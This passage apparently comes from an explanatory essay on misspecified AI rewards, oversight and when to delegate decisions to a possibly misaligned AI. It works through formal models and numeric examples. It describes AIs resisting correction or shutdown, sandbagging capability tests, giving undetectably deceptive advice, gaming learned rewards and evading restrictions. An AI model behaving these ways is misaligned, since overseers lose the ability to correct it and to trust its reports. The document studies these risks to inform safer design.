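- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the human's goals, such as an untrained neural network. Marklund and colleagues treat it as the designer's position before deploying any AI, so it plays the role of leaving the AI off.
- The primordial value is the best average true reward from an AI that knows its environment but optimises a reward containing no information about either the environment or the human's goals.

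Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at an electricity company. An agent that acts at random will probably never get a software change accepted, so it does little harm, but a superhuman agent with an arbitrary goal could do a great deal of harm. The primordial value can therefore be far below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

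The designer's difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. Let p, the attainability, be an upper limit on the chance that the AI brings about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Theorem 1 states that a reward which avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))]

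bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the primordial value recalculated with negative rewards counted as zero.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, so v = 0.01. Leaving the AI off is worth 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, and p is one in a trillion. The bracket is then about 2.33, and the designer must supply at least 2.33 trillion bits. If the designer asks people which of two outcomes they prefer, each answer supplies at most one bit, so eight billion people would each have to answer nearly 300 questions.

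The factor 1/p appears because the AI, in effect, works down its ranking of outcomes until it reaches one it can attain. The designer must therefore make sure that most of roughly the top trillion outcomes are good. Raising the chance that an outcome is good from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits for each outcome. If the AI could bring about any outcome, the designer would only need to identify a single good one.

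Avoiding catastrophe in this sense still allows a loss of 0.1. To do at least as well as leaving the AI off, the designer needs a threshold of 0.6, which raises the requirement to about 3 trillion bits.

In this example, the human loses 0.59 if the AI has an arbitrary goal and gains 0.4 if it has a perfect one, so the possible loss is about 1.5 times the possible gain. In Carey's game, the loss is 25 times the largest gain. The theorem mainly affects the probability of a fault. Carey assumes that one AI in ten has a faulty reward, but here almost any reward that a designer could feasibly specify is faulty.

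### Are the rewards of different outcomes independent?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This assumption describes human values poorly. Someone who objects to a boiled coat will object to it regardless of the weather or what else is in the basket, so one judgement applies to an enormous number of outcomes.

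Suppose the outcomes in the example fall into 1,000 types, and all outcomes of a type have the same reward. If each type independently has a 1% chance of being good, the designer can specify the true reward exactly with about 81 bits on average. The designer no longer needs trillions of bits, although the number of outcomes and how attainable they are haven't changed.

Real preferences presumably lie between these cases. In the theorem's defence, a very capable AI may find outcomes unlike any that people have judged, where familiar patterns are least reliable. This is a reason to expect more errors in unusual situations, but not to treat every outcome as unrelated to every other. The theorem is therefore evidence that a safe reward could require an impractical amount of information, but weaker evidence that it actually does.

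The theorem also assumes that the designer can't revise the reward after the AI has learned about its environment. A supervisor who judges only what the AI can do has a much easier task. In the example, an AI that proposed attainable outcomes one at a time would find a good one after about 100 proposals on average, even if it knew nothing about the human's goals. The human would have to recognise the good outcome, and the AI would have to describe each outcome accurately and wait for approval. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest updating the AI's reward as it acts, but they leave open the question of when this would prevent catastrophe.

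### Limiting capability by the right amount

A poor reward can still be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too effectively. In Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues, the AI starts by choosing at random among the uninformed policies that are best on average. It can then shift probability towards the policies its reward favours, and a number λ controls the size of the shift. If there is a chance that some of the starting policies are truly better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some reward and some λ above zero give the human more than V₀.

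The proof uses a reward made of a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. A slight shift towards policies with high scores favours truly better policies on average, because the noise is unrelated to their quality. A large shift selects the policy with the highest score, even if that score is high only because of the noise.

An example with payoffs like Carey's shows how this can happen. At first, 90% of an AI's behaviour achieves nothing, 9.99% is worth 2 to the human, and 0.01% is worth −50. The AI's reward for these behaviours is 0, 2 and 6 respectively, so it is wrong only for the rarest. Optimisation shifts the probabilities by the same rule as in the railway example, with λ in place of k.

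| Strength of optimisation, λ | Human's average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −35 |

Moderate optimisation doubles the human's reward, but doubling the strength of that optimisation produces a loss. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists for some reward but gives no method for finding it. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. To choose the right limit in this example, they would need to know about a behaviour that initially occurs once in 10,000 attempts. The limit would also sacrifice some value if the reward turned out to be correct.

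### Confusing means with ends

A slight error in the reward can cause a severe loss when the AI repeats the same action many times. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the error comes from rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. For example, someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and an AI that learns from this choice concludes that they enjoy vegetables.

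The main example has three states. An ordinary state gives the human 0, an intermediate step gives −1, and the goal gives M. From the ordinary state, the AI reaches the intermediate step with probability ε per turn if it tries. It can then stay there or move on to the goal. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 turns on average and earns the human 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a turn. Suppose the AI's reward for the intermediate step is +1 instead of −1. Completing cycles then earns the AI 101/102, or about 0.99 a turn, while staying at the intermediate step earns it 1. The AI therefore stays there forever, and the human gets −1 a turn, the worst possible average.

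The error of 2 is large, even though the goal's reward is 100, because the AI can reach the goal so rarely that the human's reward never averages even 1 per turn. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable to such errors: the AI can't visit the highly rewarding states often, and it can easily revisit states that are useful only as steps towards them.

They also prove that a common method of learning rewards can cause this error. People compare short sequences of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each sequence. If people also consider where a sequence leads, the learned reward includes the value of future success. Given unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns that future value instead of the reward.

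In earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an AI playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key. Marklund and colleagues suggest that shutdown could go wrong in the same way. If the human wants the AI to switch off, but the AI's learned reward also gives credit for steps towards switching off, the AI may keep running to collect more credit.

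The loss in the three-state example is severe but builds slowly. After the AI reaches the intermediate step, it takes 50 turns to lose 50, whereas Carey's risky action loses that much at once. A supervisor who checks every ten turns and can move the AI past that step limits the loss to about 10 each time.

### Actions that can be undone

A late correction can still save most of the value if the AI's actions are reversible. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers an AI that follows some policy for t steps before a supervisor replaces it with the best policy for the true reward. Suppose that, wherever the AI is by then, it can return to its starting state within k steps. If γ is the discount factor, the human loses at most a share

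1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ

of the difference between the best and worst total rewards available from the start. The worst that can happen is that the first t + k steps go badly and the best policy then starts from the original state.

This bound doesn't by itself guarantee a gain. Suppose the best policy is worth 2 a step and the worst is worth −50. The human can lose 2/52, or about 3.8%, of the difference between them before ending up below zero. Correcting the AI and undoing its actions can together take up to 39 steps when γ = 0.999, but only 3 when γ = 0.99, because early losses then make up more of the total.

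If the AI's first move leads permanently to one of two states, no policy can guarantee reaching the better one, because some true rewards favour one state and some the other. The AI may therefore lose the whole difference in reward before the supervisor's first correction. Turner's bound also requires "perfect corrigibility", which means that the supervisor can install any policy. Turner calls this assumption optimistic, since an AI may resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach.

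Designers can encourage reversible behaviour with a penalty similar to Nayebi's low-impact objective. Turner tested one in two small grid worlds, with a correction after ten steps and 1,000 randomly generated true rewards. In the world where the AI could push a box irreversibly into a corner, the penalised AI did better than an ordinary one for 78% of the rewards. In the other, where the AI could bump into a person, the penalised AI did better for only 49%, and Turner could not explain the difference.

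### When supervision arrives in time

The break-even formulas for Carey's games treat the loss as a fixed amount, but in several of these models it depends on when the supervisor acts. How much a quicker response helps depends on how the loss grows:

| Case | Loss before correction | Effect of acting sooner |
|---|---|---|
| AI stuck at an intermediate step | 1 a turn | Halving the delay halves the loss |
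| Laundry robot that ignores fabric | 47 after six hours, 111 after seven | Acting within four hours prevents any loss |
| Railway crash | The full loss at once | None, unless the supervisor acts before the crash |

Carey's risky action, like the railway crash, causes its loss all at once, so checking results more often doesn't help, whatever the size of the loss. The supervisor has to approve the action beforehand or stop it partway, as the button state allows. Where losses build up gradually, a supervisor can make up for a worse reward by checking more often, but only while the AI is slow enough for a person to keep up.

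## Whether to let a misaligned AI decide at all

In the supervision games so far, the AI makes the final choice and the human tries to influence it. Someone who doubts the AI's reward can first decide how much of the decision to hand over. The AI can advise while the human acts, act unless the human vetoes its choice, or act freely. *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games* (Chiba and Leong, 2023) compares the same arrangements in organisations. An advised human can do something the AI never suggested, whereas a human with only a veto must accept the AI's choice or do nothing.

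### Why free advice is safe for a rational human

Free advice can't lower the expected reward of a human who judges the adviser correctly, because they can always ignore it. This follows from Good's theorem on free information, which Neth compared with the off-switch proof. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the adviser sends message e with probability P(e), and U(A | e) is the expected value of act A after that message. Then

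Σₑ P(e) max_A U(A | e) ≥ max_A Σₑ P(e) U(A | e).

A human who picks the best act for each message can expect to do at least as well as one who commits to a single act in advance, because a human who hears the message can still pick the same act every time.

The argument requires the human to know how dishonest the adviser may be, even though the adviser need not be honest. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give a medical example in *Friend or Foe*. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and 40% of patients need it. An attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and only the AI knows how the attribute relates to need. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an honest report lets the human treat only that group and get an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can instead report that two thirds of the larger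 group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This report also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, so the human can't detect the lie. A human who believes it treats the larger group and gets an average of −0.6 per patient.

Suppose either pattern is equally likely to be true, and a hostile AI always reports the false one. A human who believes every report gets 0.3 on average from an honest AI and −0.5 from a hostile one, so they lose on average if more than 37.5% of AIs are hostile. At 40%, they get −0.02. A human who knows that 40% are hostile acts only on reports that favour treating the smaller group, where a mistake does less harm, and gets 0.04. If every AI were hostile, a human who knew this could reverse the reports and get 0.3. An AI that expected this would make its reports uninformative, which would reduce the value of its advice to 0 but no further.

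The theorem also requires, besides the assumptions that Neth questions, that gathering the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's counterexample is from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail in strategic settings, where the probabilities of the relevant facts may depend on what the human does.

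Advice can also become a decision in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal approves it, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this to AI systems that choose which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs. The managers still have formal authority, but if they approve whatever the AI recommends, they are as exposed to a misspecified reward as if the AI acted freely.

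Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI's information can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI gets an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, a false report can cause at most that 1% to be mistreated, but the same limit applies to how many patients a true report can help.

### Once the AI acts

A veto, as in the off-switch game, similarly protects the human from loss if they judge proposals correctly, can refuse before any harm occurs, and get a payoff of zero when they refuse. If the AI can act without approval, the human's payoff can fall below zero.

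In one of Chiba and Leong's examples, a city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser's reputation improves if the project succeeds, but the city bears the whole cost. The adviser therefore has the same defect as an AI whose reward omits something the human cares about. An adviser who could decide freely would always build something, and Chiba and Leong prove that giving the adviser this freedom is never the city's best arrangement. Suppose the project is worth 0.8 on average before costs, and the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4. Letting the adviser decide is then worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to the city. If the city can veto the project, it builds only when the cost is below 0.8. That happens a fifth of the time and yields 0.4 on average, so keeping a veto is worth 0.08.

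### Accuracy, alignment and reach

An AI that acts freely may still be worth having if it does some things much better than the human. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, weigh three properties against each other:

- Accuracy is how close the AI's beliefs are to the truth.
- Value alignment is how closely its objectives match the human's.
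- Reach is the range of problems it can get access to and the acts available to it there.

They first ask when a human should be willing to hand over any decision whatsoever. For an AI with the human's own values, the answer is Theorem 3.2, which Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. The human should delegate every decision if and only if they "totally trust" the AI, meaning that

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

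for every quantity X and every threshold t. Here E is the AI's expectation and E_π is the human's. If the human learns only that the AI expects X to be at least t, they must come to expect at least t as well.

In Herrmann and colleagues' example, the world is in state a or state b, and the human considers them equally likely. The AI is 80% confident of a when the state is a, and 90% confident of b when the state is b. One option is worth 1 in a and −1 in b, and the other is worth the reverse, so the human expects 0 from either. In state a, the AI chooses the first option because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from it. In state b, it chooses the second because it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The AI picks the better option in each state, so delegating is worth 1. The human can totally trust this AI because its beliefs are closer to the truth than the human's in both states.

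A small change to the example shows how demanding total trust is. Suppose the human starts out 90% sure of a. Delegating the original choice is still worth 1, compared with 0.8 if the human chooses alone. But the human would also accept a bet that wins 1 in a and loses 5 in b, for an expected 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The AI never gives a more than 80%, so it expects −0.2 at best and declines. The human should therefore keep this decision, even though they expect the AI's squared error to be less than half their own (0.037 against 0.09). *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) sets out the general link between trust and accuracy. Total trust requires the human to expect the AI to be at least as accurate as they are under every strictly proper measure, and squared error is only one of these.

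Theorem 3.4 covers an AI whose values may differ from the human's. It requires the AI to prefer one act to another whenever the human would do so after learning exactly what the AI believes and values. This must hold for every pair of acts and every kind of AI the human might be dealing with.

The proof shows why a rare fault is enough to violate the condition. If one kind of AI ranks two acts wrongly, the proof constructs a decision between two acts that differ only when the AI is of that kind. Delegating this decision gains nothing with any other AI and loses something with the faulty one. So a sign error in one AI in a million rules out delegating everything. The construction depends on an assumption called richness, which makes such acts available. Few real decisions look like this, so the theorem is a good reason not to delegate every conceivable decision but a weak one for refusing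 to delegate any particular kind.

### Delegating one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues use an example to show that a limited task requires much less. A ticket pays 1 if it rains, and the human must choose whether to let the AI make the buying decision before the price is known. The human thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The AI is badly underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance whenever it is coming and 40% whenever it isn't. At a price of 0.5, the human expects to gain 0 from buying, while the AI buys only when it is going to rain and earns 0.25 on average. At 0.9, the AI wrongly declines even when rain is coming, but the human wouldn't have bought the ticket either. At every price, delegating is at least as good as deciding alone.

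In another of their examples, Bob has the wrong values. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. If she decides, she opens it and gets 2 on average. If Bob decides, he first learns one of the three payoffs that is not in the box. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut only if he had ruled out the 8, and she would get 2.33 on average. But Bob adds a constant to the payoff from opening the box, either +4 or −3 with equal probability. With +4 he always opens it, and with −3 he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5. Alice's average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself, because Bob's wrong values lose her 0.42, more than the 0.33 she gains from his information.

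A smaller constant error in Bob's values, anywhere between −1.5 and +1, would leave all his choices unchanged, and Alice would still get the full 2.33 by delegating. For a given kind of decision, the human can therefore tolerate misalignment if it doesn't change the AI's choices, or if the loss from the changed choices is smaller than the value of the AI's information.

### How reach changes the problem

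Delegation also affects which decisions come up. An AI may have options that no human has, and it may face situations that a human never would, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Herrmann and colleagues isolate this effect by giving Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values. Alice has access to three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She leaves the last one shut, so if she is equally likely to face each box, she gets 0.67 on average. Bob has access to the same three boxes and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face each of the five, he gets 1.9 on average. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he charged 1.20 each time.

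Reach increases the harm from a fault as readily as the benefit from sound judgement. If the box worth 5 is replaced with one worth −50, which Bob opens because of a sign error, the average becomes (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 − 50)/5 = −9.1. The error would never have mattered if Bob had access only to Alice's three boxes. An AI's good performance on problems people already face is therefore little evidence of how it will perform on problems that only it will face.

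### When the bias is known, and when it isn't

Economists have long studied delegation to agents with different aims, and the classic models assume that the principal (the person delegating) knows how different they are. Aghion and Tirole describe the difference by a congruence parameter α. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to them, the agent's favourite is worth αB on average. Let E be the chance that the principal finds out what the projects are worth, and e the chance that the agent does. Leaving out the effort of finding out, the principal gets

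- EB + (1 − E)eαB by keeping authority
- eαB + (1 − e)EB by delegating.

If E and e were the same whether or not the principal delegated, keeping authority would always be better, by Ee(1 − α)B. Delegation can be better because agents work harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them. For example, suppose B is 10, α is 0.6, and delegation raises e from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers E from 0.3 to 0.1. The principal then gets 5.5 by delegating and 5.1 by keeping authority. If α is 0.4 instead, the principal gets 3.7 by delegating and 4.4 by keeping authority.

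This argument applies poorly to Carey's AI, which makes the same calculations whether or not anyone can overrule it. The human would give up control without getting any more initiative from the AI. Aghion and Tirole also assume α is positive, so an uninformed principal benefits from approving the agent's proposal. In Carey's first game, the human could get at most 1.5 on average, and the faulty AI's favourite action is worth −24 to the human, so α is −16.

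Dessein's (2002) *Authority and Communication in Organizations* shows that a principal should let an agent decide, rather than only advise, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the standard version of the model, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent knows, and the principal loses the squared distance from it. Suppose the agent always wants a number 0.05 too high. If the agent decides, the principal loses 0.05² = 0.0025. If the agent only advises, it has a reason to exaggerate, so only vague messages are credible and the principal loses about 0.016 on average. Without the agent, the principal would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. Advice is therefore still better than no adviser, but a principal who insists on it gives up about a sixth of the reduction in loss that letting the agent decide would bring.

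Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes an exception that matters for AI, in which a veto is better than letting the agent act freely, however small the conflict. This happens when the veto stops the agent from proposing bad projects it would otherwise carry out, and such projects are likely enough.

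Uncertainty about an AI's bias weakens the case for letting it act freely. With squared losses, the average loss from an AI that acts freely is the square of its average bias plus the variance of the bias. A known bias of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01. Suppose instead that nine AIs in ten have no bias and the tenth is off by 1. The average bias is still 0.1, but the average loss is 0.1, which is worse than the 0.083 from deciding without an AI. A human who knows only the average bias therefore can't tell whether to delegate.

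Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, find that lowering the average bias of AIs and narrowing its spread are complements, so developers gain more from reducing one when the other is already low. They also examine whether a designer should base an AI's permissions on its test results, given that an AI can hide an ability in tests but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can do as well as if they knew each AI's bias, because the more biased AIs can't pass the harder tests. If more capable AIs are more biased, they can deliberately do badly on the tests to look weak, and the designer should give every AI the same permissions.

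*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who has no probabilities to work with, but knows the direction of the agent's bias and an upper limit on its size. The principal wants to minimize the worst-case loss. The best rule is the one that would be best if the agent had the largest possible bias. It always allows one default action, forbids a range of actions just above it, and sometimes allows choices from a higher range, with limits drawn at random. Because of the forbidden range, the agent leaves the default only when the circumstances call for a large change.

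Forbidding one option can also be better than allowing all of them or only one. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, study a worker who knows which of three projects, A, B or C, suits the circumstances. Usually the manager and the worker want the same project, but in one situation the manager wants A and the worker wants C. If the chance of that conflict is 40%, full freedom is worth 60 to the manager, forbidding C is worth 70, and allowing only A is worth 64. In their experiment, managers who delegated imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely.

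### Which restriction rescues the sign-error game

In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, the AI in Carey's first game contributes only reach. It is no more accurate than the human, who already knows θ and the true reward. Its value is that it can take the risky action, worth 2 or −50, and the safe one, worth 1, while the human gets 0 without it. The best the human can get from each arrangement follows from Carey's payoffs:

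| Arrangement | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| The AI only advises | 0 |
| The AI proposes an action and the human can veto it | 1.45 |
| The AI hears orders but chooses freely | −1.05 |
| The AI can take only the safe action | 1 |
| The human learns θ, then permits only one action | 1.5 |

Advice doesn't help here because the human has nothing to learn from it and can't carry out the actions alone. The veto is worth as much as the hard-coded override without a detour. A faulty AI would propose the risky action openly because its formula gives it no reason to expect a refusal.

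Someone who has to set the permissions before knowing θ, such as a manufacturer, should remove the risky action if the chance of a fault is above 1/51, or about 2%, because removing it gives up 0.5 with a correct AI and saves 25 with a faulty one. Between 2% and the break-even probability of 5.9%, the human would gain from an AI with both actions but would gain more from one with only the safe action. Bergemann and colleagues' tests wouldn't help the manufacturer, because correct and faulty AIs are equally capable.

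If the human can set the permissions after learning θ, they keep the full 1.5 no matter how common faults are. The AI then makes no decisions, but this doesn't hurt the human because the AI has no information of its own. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's example, the worker does know something the manager doesn't, so a rule that allows only one project leaves that knowledge unused.

Trial and error is a poor substitute for a restriction in this game. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a human could learn from repeated delegation whether delegating benefits them, but note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. One loss of 50 cancels the average gain from 33 rounds with a correct AI.

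The restriction must also hold against an AI that tries to get around it. If a faulty AI gets around the ban on the risky action with probability r, the manufacturer's version is worth 1 − 2.5r, which is positive when r is below 40%. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 50, r must be below 2%.
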